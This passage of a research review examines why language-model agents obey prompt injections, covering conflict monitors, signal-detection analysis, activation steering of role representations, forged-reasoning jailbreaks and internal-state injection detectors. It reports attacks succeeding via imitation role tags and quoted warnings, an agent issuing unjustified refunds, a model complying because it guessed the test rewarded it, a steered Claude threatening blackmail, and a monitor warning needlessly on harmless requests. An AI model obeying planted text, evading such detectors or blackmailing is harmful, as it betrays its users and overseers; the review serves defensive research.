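If a model can detect a conflict when asked, a simple remedy is to ask it every time. Kariyappa and Suh tested two ways to do this, neither of which requires training. The first, a parallel input monitor, is a second run of the same model that reads the conversation while the main run starts its reply. It checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If so, the software discards the reply, inserts a warning describing the conflict, and starts again. With the second, a sequential output monitor, the model finishes a draft, reviews it for violations and rewrites it if necessary. The input monitor added 17% to the median response time and the output monitor added 48%.

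The output monitor cut violations of the formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Both monitors also reduced successful injections against Gemma on AgentDojo from 3.69% to zero, with no loss of ordinary performance. However, when Claude acted as its own input monitor, it issued unnecessary warnings on 12.2% of harmless formatting requests.

The failures that survived are more informative about the two explanations. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, these failures had shifted away from identification and resolution towards realisation. The researchers then ran adaptive attacks, in which another model revised its attempt up to eight times. The input monitor cut successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, and it had fired on almost all of the attacks that still succeeded. In those cases the model had received a warning that described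 the conflict, so failing to notice the conflict can't explain why it gave in. The output monitor fired on far fewer of the successful attacks, because it judged the drafts acceptable. Claude, for example, often approved refusals that quoted the phrase they were supposed to protect.

Warning an agent about an injection can even make the attack more likely to succeed. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 93% to 100% of injections against several models of about 8 billion parameters and responded with a reminder that quoted the planted text. On Qwen3-8B, the reminder raised the attack success rate from 13% to 29%. The paper attributes the increase to these models treating the quotation as the latest instruction and following it. If so, even when the monitor detected an injection correctly, its reminder could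 cause a new perception failure in the agent.

### When two whole tasks compete

Most research on the instruction hierarchy uses conflicts in which at least one instruction is a restriction, such as a word limit. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between two complete tasks, which are closer to what an injection creates. They wrote 99 text-processing instructions and combined them in pairs. In each pair, the instruction in the system message is to transform the user's message, and the instruction in the user's message is to transform the system message. For example, the first might be to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the second to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. Software computes the correct output for each task, so the grading is exact.

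Before any training, the six models tested produced the system's output on 9.7% (Qwen3.6-27B) to 55.0% (Nemotron3.5-Lightning) of the 9,544 pairs. The researchers also sorted failures from nine models by Kariyappa and Suh's stages. Realisation was the largest category for eight of the nine, making up 69.1% to 98.2% of the failures examined.

Those percentages leave out the clearest failure, in which a model carries out the user's task perfectly, because the researchers examined only answers that matched neither task. The size of the missing group can be calculated from the published totals, and adding that group back gives these shares of all 9,544 pairs.

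| Model | Did the system's task | Did the user's task | Identification failure | Resolution failure | Realisation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B-it | 42.3% | 23.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.8% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 9.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeekV4-Flash | 51.9% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 45.7% |

Gemma4-12B-it obeyed the lower-ranked instruction on almost a quarter of the pairs, more often than it failed at any single stage. The other two models hardly ever did this. The study doesn't establish why Gemma did, since nobody examined the reasoning behind those answers.

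The high realisation figures are also less informative than they seem, because some of the tasks are hard to do without a computer program, such as applying a cipher to a whole message or sorting all its characters by numeric code. A model that chose the right task but made a mistake in the cipher counts as a realisation failure, even though its lack of skill has little in common with an agent deciding against an upload and then performing it.

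Chen and colleagues next trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it to prefer the system's output over the user's on these pairs. They measured the effect on four other benchmarks, which include instructions planted in tool results, by dividing each model's performance with conflict by its performance without conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. In one test, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command it found in a file while analysing a software repository. After training, it summarised the repository and asked before installing anything. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by +1.7 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Gemma. A few ratios exceeded 100%, which they interpret as over-defence. They did not test adaptive attacks.

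Every pair of instructions in the training data also appears with the roles reversed, so the model is trained to follow a given instruction in one example and disregard it in the other. The gain therefore cannot come from learning which wording to obey or which wording looks hostile. The model must have used the role tags or the order of the messages, which also identifies the roles because the system message always comes first. The gain could still come either from representing the difference in tags or order more clearly or from giving it more weight.

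### Separating discrimination from readiness to act

Signal detection theory can also be used to distinguish failures, and it requires only a model's behaviour. Psychologists developed it for experiments in which people report whether they noticed a faint signal. A person who reports many signals may have good eyesight or may just say yes a lot, and the theory provides a way to separate the two.

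For an agent, let H be the share of the user's directives that it follows and F the share of injected directives that it follows. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how differently the agent treats the two kinds of directive, and is zero if it follows both equally often. The criterion, c, measures the agent's general reluctance to act on a directive, and is negative if it acts readily.

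Suppose an agent follows 95% of its user's directives and 40% of injected ones. After its developer adds a warning, it follows 80% of the user's directives and 10% of the injected ones. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the warning had changed only the agent's reluctance.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
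| After the warning | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Reluctance changed, sensitivity as before | 77% | 12% | 1.90 | +0.22 |

The attack success rate fell by three quarters, but the second and third rows are nearly the same. Most of the improvement came from the agent becoming reluctant to follow any directive, including its user's, rather than from a better grasp of who is entitled to give orders.

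### Why low sensitivity does not prove misperception

Perception failures and authority failures both lower sensitivity (d′), so a low d′ doesn't show which one occurred. An agent that follows 95% of its user's directives and 95% of those on webpages has a d′ of zero. It may be unable to tell the two kinds of directive apart, or it may tell them apart perfectly but treat webpages as entitled to give orders. The criterion doesn't identify authority failures either, because it measures only a general readiness to act, whereas an authority failure concerns one source in particular.

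Based on Dong and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-27B had a d′ of about 1.8 without a rule in the system prompt and 3.3 with it, if the share of ordinary tasks completed stands in for H. That substitute is rough because tasks fail for other reasons too. The model could evidently recognise most injections without the rule, so the rise in d′ probably came from how it responded to them.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how far a model's answers can diverge from the information in its activations. The study asked six open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock calculated d′ both for the models' answers and for linear probes on their activations. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The d′ values for the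 answers were mostly near zero, and some were clearly negative. After assistant training, Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper articles, so it tended to rate human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. A general preference for one answer cannot produce a negative d′, so the model was using real differences between the texts in the wrong direction.

These probes do not show that the models represented the answer, since a classifier that only counted words did as well or better. Judging who wrote a text is also a different task from deciding whom to obey. But Laubrock also found that probes for whether a negated statement was true were almost perfect in every model, even though several base models answered that question poorly until they had assistant training. And when Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training, its answers on newspaper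 articles and textbook summaries improved, while the probe results on the texts themselves changed little. So what looks like a failure of perception can come from a model misusing information it has, and training can correct the use without changing the information.

### What system prompts change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to refusals. They counted a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm, so here a lower c means the model refuses more readily. They tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harm or distrusting quoted text, at three levels of detail.

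The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. Prompts that prioritized refusal gave an average c of 0.30, and those that prioritized answering gave 0.55. All 13 models differed in the same direction. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, but left d′ almost unchanged at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. The priority named in the prompt also affected d′, though much less than it affected c. d′ varied far more between models, from an average of 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the researchers tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

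The study therefore gives a reason to suspect that a warning in the system prompt makes agents more cautious without making them more discerning. It doesn't show that this happens with injections, because the requests differed in whether they were harmful, not in who made them. Gupta and Tanwisuth also say that their d′ does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. The Qwen3.5-27B figures above are evidence against this suspicion, since the rule reduced successful injections there without making the model fail more ordinary tasks. A rule about where instructions may come from gives a model something more specific to apply than a general call for caution does.

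Researchers can also shift a model's criterion by changing its internals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked 44 open models whether using a given tool made sense in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a damp room. Within a family of models, sensitivity generally rose with size. Steering the activations, or training a model to imitate its own steered copy, shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. On a separate benchmark, steering made a Mistral model call a tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, while its accuracy fell by three points. If steering reduces successful injections, researchers therefore have to check that the agent still acts on its user's requests, because steering may only have made the agent passive.

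The two measures are not always this easy to separate. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether changing temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would shift only the criterion, and found that it also changed sensitivity (d′). A change in d′ after an intervention is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model has learned to tell sources apart.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the model decided

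Kariyappa and Suh's stages depend on the model's written reasoning, and there is good evidence that this can mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Other work finds that the decision sometimes comes before the reasoning. According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple probe can predict the final answer to some reasoning problems from the model's activations before the model has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for decisions to call a tool, which is the kind of decision an injection targets. By steering the activations, they reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

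A model's written reasoning seems to matter more when the model needs it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easier exam questions the answer could be read from the model's activations long before the text reached a conclusion, but on harder ones the reasoning was more genuine. The studies summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* likewise found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it.

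Injections seem to fall somewhere in between. Jia and colleagues took banking tasks where Qwen3-8B only sometimes obeyed the injection, cut its reasoning off partway through, and had it continue several times from the same point. After 30% of the reasoning, the text so far accounted for 36% of the variation in outcome that was still undecided when the model read the injection. After 70%, it accounted for 62%. The reasoning therefore helps determine what the model does, rather than just describing a decision already made.

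The effect of reasoning also depended on the attack. When the injection posed as a message from the user, letting the model reason lowered the share of variation already settled at the moment of reading by 25 percentage points. When the injection openly claimed to override earlier instructions, the drop was 6 points and could have been chance, although the model reasoned for about as long. Jia and colleagues suggest that the disguised request leaves the model weighing two requests that both seem to come from its user, which would be a perception failure followed by real deliberation. More deliberation lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model.

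Doubts about whether written reasoning reflects how a model decided affect realisation failures more than any other category. If a model writes that it should ignore the page and then uploads the file, it may have decided correctly but failed to act on that decision. Or it may have deferred to the page all along, and what it wrote had no effect on what it did. In that case, the scheme has misclassified an authority failure as a realisation failure. The same doubt applies to the turns where Dong and colleagues found that the agent noted a risk in its reasoning but did nothing effective about it.

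A recorded failure to identify an injection can also be misleading. Halfway through its reasoning in one of the banking runs, the model had written only about finding last month's bill and the user's message being unclear, not about the injected instruction to change the password. It then changed the password, and so did all four continuations from the halfway point. If the rest of the reasoning didn't mention the instruction either, Kariyappa and Suh's scoring would record that the model never identified it, even though the model carried it out.

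## Whether a model's sense of role causes it to obey

Ye and colleagues found that planted commands succeed more often when the model represents them as the user's words. This correlation alone does not establish the perception account, on which the model obeys because it has mistaken the speaker. If something else both makes the model obey and raises Userness, correcting the mistake would leave the agent just as easy to hijack.

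### How wording could raise both

In the agent experiment, framings that attributed the upload command to the user tended to raise its Userness. They may also have set the command apart from the surrounding article or made it sound like a task. Either effect could lead the agent to act, regardless of who it takes to be speaking. Mogford compares the role probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever accurately even though cooling the thermometer won't cure the patient.

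Charles Ye, the paper's first author, replied in the comments as charlescye with an argument borrowed from economics. When researchers can't set a cause directly, they can sometimes vary something that encourages it. A health trial can't force people to exercise, for example, but it can mail gym vouchers to a random half of them. If the vouchers affect health only by getting people to exercise, then

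effect of exercise = (difference in health between the halves) / (difference in exercise between the halves)

In Ye's version, the framing corresponds to the voucher, role confusion to exercise, and the upload to health. Obedience can't have caused the Userness scores, because the researchers measured them before the model responded. A hidden common cause would have to influence obedience, respond to false claims about the speaker, and vary with the real role tags around identical text, since the probe learned only from those tags. Ye argues that anything realistic that meets these conditions is the role itself or a component of it.

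The weak point is the assumption of a single hidden cause. The framing could raise Userness by one route and obedience by another, just as a gym voucher could improve health without any exercise if the gym has a clinic inside. Ye and colleagues partly guarded against this by showing that Userness predicted success even among framings that all named the user. But those framings still differed in formatting, which could affect how much the command stands out.

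The phrase "a component of it" also leaves open which of the two explanations is right. A user tag marks who is speaking and that the text is a request to act on. An internal state that means "act on this" would vary with the tag, respond to false claims and lead to obedience, so it would meet all of Ye's conditions. Yet a model could be in that state while correctly representing the command as part of a webpage, which would be an authority failure.

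There is some separate evidence that models misperceive forged reasoning. One of Ye's co-authors added a system prompt telling three OpenAI models to look out for fabricated reasoning. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b, and fell only from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but failed to recognise the forgery.

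### A replication that could not settle the question

Mogford tried to test the cause directly by changing the model's activations but not the text. The tests used gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests, each with forged reasoning either in the model's own style or reworded in ordinary prose. Forgeries in the model's style succeeded 75% of the time, and the reworded ones 25%.

Mogford first steered the activations along the role probe's reasoning direction. When both kinds of forgery had a CoTness of about 93%, the styled ones still succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded ones 25%. Random directions changed neither the CoTness nor the behaviour. Mogford withdrew the initial conclusion that CoTness is a by-product after checking whether the method could change the outcome at all. The check steered along the difference between the model's activations on successful and refused attacks, which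 should be a good direction for controlling obedience. Pushing the reworded forgeries towards compliance lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing the styled ones towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. These changes amount to one and two of the 16 requests, so the method was too weak to detect an effect of CoTness.

A stronger method reduced the jailbreak's success but did not show that role was responsible. Mogford copied activations at three layers from the run with the reworded forgery into the run with the styled one, and success fell from 75% to 25%. To isolate role, Mogford then swapped only the part of the activations that the role probe uses, amplified until it was large enough to affect behaviour. Equally large changes in random directions reduced success about as much. The jailbreak seems to have been so fragile that any large disturbance would stop it.

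Mogford leans towards the by-product view for two other reasons. About 95% of the difference between the styled and reworded activations lies outside the directions that the role probe uses, and CoTness stops predicting success once style is held fixed. Neither reason is strong, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on behaviour, and CoTness varies much less within one style, which makes any relationship harder to find.

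Ye agrees that the probe's directions measure role confusion downstream and don't cause it. The authors' early steering results looked good but were not robust. The failure to steer with the probe therefore doesn't refute their claim, but the claim then rests on the argument about framings.

### Steering the command towards the user

Other researchers followed up in August 2026 and got a much larger effect on the same model by building the steering direction differently. They reused the task of summarising a webpage that contains an upload command. In one version, plain text attributed the command to the user, and in the other it attributed the same command to a tool. The direction was the average difference between the two versions in the model's activations on the command's words.

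Adding this difference to a command attributed to a tool raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80% as the strength of the intervention increased. Subtracting it from a command attributed to the user lowered success to almost zero. The role probe, applied three layers later, showed that Userness had moved in the intended direction. A random direction raised success much less. The experiment used 50 attempts at each strength for the role difference and 20 for the random direction.

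This is better evidence of causation than the correlations, because the researchers changed the outcome while keeping the words the same. It also suggests why Mogford's first attempt failed, since a direction that distinguishes roles well may not be effective at changing behaviour. But the new direction contains every effect that the two attributions have on the command's activations. If one of those effects is to mark the command as something to act on, the authority account would predict the same rise in success. The experiment also covered only one model and didn't test the reasoning role.

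### Separating role from readiness to obey

Random directions are a weaker control than they seem. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then tried simple jailbreaks on them. Depending on the trait, the success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. For one type of attack, the overlap between each trait's direction and the model's refusal direction predicted at least 85% of the variation in success rate between traits in five of the six models. Removing the overlapping part of the trait's direction reduced the effect.

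A Userness direction could work in the same way, by making the agent less inclined to refuse. Comparing it with a random direction would not reveal the problem, because a random direction would rarely overlap much with refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises the same concern about experiments that steer a model's awareness of being tested and credit any change in safety to that awareness. Steering can also put a model into a state it would never reach without steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore distinguishes controlling a model's answer from recreating the activations it naturally computes with.

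A sound test of whether role confusion causes obedience would need to do three things:

- Change the role representation while keeping the wording fixed. If role matters, the agent's behaviour should change.
- Change the wording while holding the role representation fixed. If wording works only through role, this should have no effect.
- Check that the intervention doesn't just make the agent more obedient. An agent that now takes the command to be its user's should still refuse anything it would refuse from its user, and it should name the user when asked who made the request.

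The August experiment did the first and came close to the second, since the agent rarely uploaded the file when the researchers pushed the representation towards a tool, even though the text named the user. The experiment did not include the third.

Yu and colleagues isolated the role component more strictly. Using the difference between commands to execute and commands to summarise, they calculated a role direction for Qwen-2.5-7B. They then took 100 pairs of requests, one about the weather and one asking for a sum, and copied only the part of the activations along that direction from one run into the other:

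h′ = h + P(h_D − h)

Here h is the original activation, h_D is the activation from the other run, and P keeps only the part along the role direction. Copying the role part in layers 18 to 22 changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs. Copying everything except that part changed it in 4% to 7%. Between layers 8 and 16, copying the role part changed none of the choices.

This is weaker evidence that role drives action than it looks, because both requests in every pair were genuine user requests, so there was no difference in role to copy. A direction that switches the model between a weather tool and a calculator must also carry information about what to do next, as the contrast between executing and summarising would suggest. The researchers acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along the direction rather than the effect of changing role alone.

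Reducing the same direction did little against injections in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The attack success rate stayed near its original 34.6% on Qwen and fell only from 32.5% to 31.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Reducing a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks worked better, lowering the rate to 21.2% on Qwen and 19.5% on Llama. That direction could reflect any difference between successful and failed attacks, so the result doesn't show that the model's sense of role was responsible. The intervention also failed to reduce adaptive attacks on Llama, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without it and 27.4% with it.

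### The same words under different tags

Researchers can also keep an instruction's wording the same and change the tag around it. This doesn't require access to a model's activations, so it works on closed models too. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, tested 42 models with a little over 5,000 injection attempts, most of which asked for a harmless marker phrase. The clearest result came from Claude Opus 5. When an instruction to ignore the question and output the phrase was in a tool result, the model obeyed it in none of six trials. It obeyed in all six when the same text was in a user turn.

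With only six trials in each condition, zero out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to about 46%, and six out of six with a rate as low as 54%. But if the tag made no difference, a split this extreme would occur only about once in 460 tests, so the tag almost certainly affected this model's behaviour. Memorised attack wording can't explain the difference, because both conditions used the same wording.

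Imitation role tags could still deceive Opus 5. When Fisher put them around the instruction in the tool result, the model obeyed in two of six trials with one format and five of six with another. It never obeyed the same wording without them. This is what a perception failure would look like in a model that relies on tags, since it obeys an outsider's text when that text seems to be under a trusted tag.

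Other models were far less consistent:

| Model | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 31 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 75 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 of 32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80 of 90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80 of 90 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters) | 80 of 90 |

Success also depended heavily on what the injection asked for. Across 16 of the larger models, a calm instruction to add the phrase to the answer succeeded in 85 of 96 trials, while an equally calm instruction to replace the answer with the phrase succeeded in 33 of 96. Both instructions were in tool results, so a difference in tags can't explain the gap. Models seem more likely to obey an injection when they can also do the user's task.

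In a more realistic test, a support ticket contained an injected instruction to issue an unjustified refund. The agents issued 34 refunds in 144 trials, and 12 of the 16 models issued at least one. Qwen3.5-397B identified the marker-phrase injection as an attack in most trials, but still complied in 39. It sometimes reasoned that the test would reward compliance. This looks like an authority failure, but the model was mistaken about what the tester wanted, and a real attack might not prompt the same reasoning.

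In a larger test, Syed and Yasaei (2026) compared placements more systematically. For *Same Payload, Different Channel*, they wrote 98 malicious instructions and tried them on ten open models, five of which their developers promote for tool use. They found that giving a model tools made it more likely to obey, even when the instruction stayed in the user's message. A fair comparison between a user's message and a tool therefore has to make the same tools available in both cases.

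| Placement of the instruction | Models promoted for tool use | General models |
|---|---|---|
| User message, no tools available | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| User message, tools available | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| System message | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Tool description or output | 40.9% | 41.9% |

Most of the last row comes from instructions in tool descriptions, which models read when deciding which tool to use. The 24 instructions that arrived in tool output, as in an ordinary indirect injection, succeeded 6.7% of the time with the models promoted for tool use and 16.7% of the time with the others. Those rates were 19.4 and 26.7 points lower than when the same instructions appeared in a user message. So placement influences many open models, even if their internal role scores follow style more closely than tags. However, the general models obeyed the system message less often than the user message, the reverse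 of what the instruction hierarchy requires.

Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool output as data. Their comparison of instructions placed in tool descriptions with those placed in tool output is less tightly controlled than the rest of the study, because the instructions came from different sets of cases.

Moving text to another role often also changes its position. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the two effects by giving Qwen3.5-27B false advice about exam questions it normally answered correctly. Moving the advice from the end of the system message to the start of the user message, which changes the tag but hardly changes the position, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points. Moving it within the user message had a much larger effect. Advice with a false argument caused errors on 67.2% of questions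 when it came before the question, but 40.4% when it came after the answer options. Advice without an argument caused more errors when it came after the options than when it came before the question.

Ni tested advice rather than commands and never used a tool tag, so the finding doesn't contradict the results for tool output. Another of Ni's results fits the view that who a text comes from has little effect on models. A correct worked answer shown before the false advice protected the model about equally well whether it appeared as the model's own earlier reply or as another participant's.

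### Adjusting how much each instruction counts

Balp-Straffon and colleagues and Zeng tried to restore the instruction hierarchy by adding a direction to the activations. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, instead adjust how much each instruction contributes to the reply. Their method, V-Steer, works on attention, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. Each attention head calculates a weighted sum:

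o = Σ α_t v_t

The weight α_t is how much the head attends to token t, and v_t is the information it takes from that token. V-Steer first estimates, for each head, how much the system's instruction and the user's conflicting instruction contribute to the first word of the reply. Where the user's instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies v_t by 3.5 for tokens in the system's instruction and by 0.25 for tokens in the user's, without changing the model's weights.

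Without V-Steer, three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt's demand in 4.3% to 17.8% of replies on the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. With V-Steer, they followed it in 70.2% to 92.0%. When the system prompt instead included an added instruction to always follow the demand, they did so in at most 31.7% of replies. The improvement from V-Steer was smaller on IHEval, which covers a wider range of conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 11.4% to 38.3%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 42.8% to 63.8%.

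V-Steer requires labels showing which text belongs to the system and which to the user, so the gains don't show that the models could make this distinction themselves. The method can also favor the lower-ranking source. Zeng and colleagues placed two demands in the user's message, one attributed to an intern and the other to a chief executive, and used V-Steer to strengthen the intern's and weaken the executive's. Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the executive fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. V-Steer therefore adjusts the influence of chosen text more than it repairs the model's own ranking.

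When the software can't pick out the conflicting sentences, it adjusts the whole system and user messages, which can lower the model's performance on other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a gentler setting it fell only to 64.2%, while obedience to the system instruction still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the two instructions agreed, V-Steer lowered the average IHEval score by 2.0 points, with larger losses on safety tasks.

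V-Steer bears on the causal dispute because it changes which instruction the model follows without aiming to change how the model identifies the speaker. The model could likewise follow a planted request because the request's words contribute strongly to its next action, even if it identifies the source correctly. But Zeng and colleagues didn't measure role representations before and after the adjustment. The values they amplify may carry information about the speaker along with the content of the instruction, so V-Steer could be making the system's role clearer as well as strengthening the effect of its instruction.

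## What detectors that read internal states measure

Several research groups have built detectors that read a model's activations or attention and flag an injection before the agent acts on it. If such a detector works, the model's internal state must differ when an injection is present. That difference could mean that the model has recognised a command from a third party. It could also reflect unusual wording, or the planted text's existing influence on the reply, so a detector's success does not by itself favour either the perception or the authority explanation.

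### Comparing the model before and after it reads

One early detector looked for changes in the task the model was about to perform. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, called such a change task drift. They first gave the model only the user's request and recorded its activations at the last token. They then gave it the request followed by a retrieved document, recorded the activations at the new last token, and subtracted:

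Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

A linear classifier trained on these differences separated clean documents from documents with an injected task. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on six models of the time, even though the test attacks included jailbreaks and malicious requests that were not in the training data.

The classifier's labels recorded only whether the document contained an injected task, although the term "drift" suggests that it detects a change in what the model will do. Two checks suggest that the classifier still picked up something about how the model interprets the text. A question phrased as a direct instruction set off the classifier more than the same question occurring naturally in a passage. The signal also fell considerably when the prompt stated that the text contained instructions the model should ignore. A detector of suspicious wording alone would not respond to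 that statement, so the signal probably depends in part on whether the model takes the text to be addressed to it.

### Tracking where attention goes

*Attention Tracker* measures how much a model attends to its trusted instruction. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that in some attention heads the last token of the input normally attends strongly to that instruction, and that an injection draws the attention away. They call this the distraction effect.

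To find these heads, they took 30 random sentences as harmless data and appended a basic injection to a copy of each. For every head, they added up the attention that the last token paid to the instruction's tokens:

A = Σ α_i, over the tokens i of the trusted instruction

They kept a head only if its values with and without the injection were far apart:

μ_normal − 4σ_normal > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

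Here μ is the mean of A and σ is its standard deviation. At test time, the detector averages A over the chosen heads and raises an alarm if this focus score falls below a cut-off. The detector needs no training on real attacks. Hung and colleagues found that attack types with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction.

A fixed cut-off doesn't transfer well to long documents. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Attention Tracker on six sets of clean text. It raised no false alarms on the four sets of short texts, but wrongly flagged 98% and 99% of the two sets of long documents. The task-drift detector wrongly flagged 71% and 86% of the same two sets. A long document probably draws attention away from the instruction whether or not it contains an injection. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests the method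 on agents, proposes replacing the cut-off with a trained classifier.

### Detecting that a text contains an instruction

Zou and colleagues' detector, PIShield, is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. They inserted an ordinary instruction into half of 20,000 texts, then fitted a classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and kept the layer with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. On average, the probe wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections.

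These results are good, but they don't show whether the model represents where an instruction came from. PIShield reads the document inside a user message without the user's actual request, so the planted instruction has no trusted one to conflict with. Clean and contaminated texts also have the same tag. The probe can therefore learn only whether a text contains an instruction, as Zou and colleagues intended. It would presumably also flag helpful instructions that agents need, such as a checkout page's request to log in.

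*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstructDetector, which combines activations with gradients. Gradients measure how much a small change inside the model would change a chosen output. They add information about what the output is sensitive to, but the detector is still meant to detect whether outside content contains an instruction.

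### Reading unspoken words

The Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic, translates activations into words instead of a single score. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the model's final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average this effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

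J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The matrix J maps the activations h to the final layer. The model already uses the matrix W to turn its final activations into a score for each possible token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects particular to one context.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the lens returned "injection" and "fake" when Claude read search results that contained a prompt injection. Neither word was in the text. This is more direct evidence of recognition than a probe's score, because the researchers did not train the lens to find injections. But it is a single example, and it doesn't show whether the recognition affected what Claude did.

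Other experiments show that the representations the lens finds can affect behaviour. When Anthropic replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. In a staged scenario designed to tempt a model into blackmail, the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone, but it sometimes threatened to after the researchers removed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the pattern for "injection" in the same way would test whether a model resists attacks because it recognises them.

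In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could return "fake" but not "this came from the webpage and not from the user". Its readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

### Successful and failed attacks scored separately

In October 2026, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B: Attention Tracker, PIShield, the Jacobian lens, Ye and colleagues' role probes, and Dong and colleagues' exposure probes. Each prompt was a user message with one part labelled as the task and another as external content. The comparison used 2,000 attacks for each model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. A third model judged whether each response had materially followed the planted instructions. By that standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

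The table gives the AUROC for successful and failed attacks, each measured against the same harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
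| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker was the best at detecting successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was the best at detecting failed ones. An overall score doesn't show this difference. Across all 2,000 attacks on Qwen, Attention Tracker scores 0.794 and PIShield 0.793, although they tend to detect different attacks.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* suggests that PIShield and the Jacobian lens measure whether the model recognises an injection, while the other three methods measure how much the injection influences the reply. Timing can't explain this difference, because PIShield and the exposure probe are in different groups but both read the model's state at the end of the prompt. However, the exposure probe doesn't fit neatly into its group, because its training labels recorded whether an injection was present, not what effect it had.

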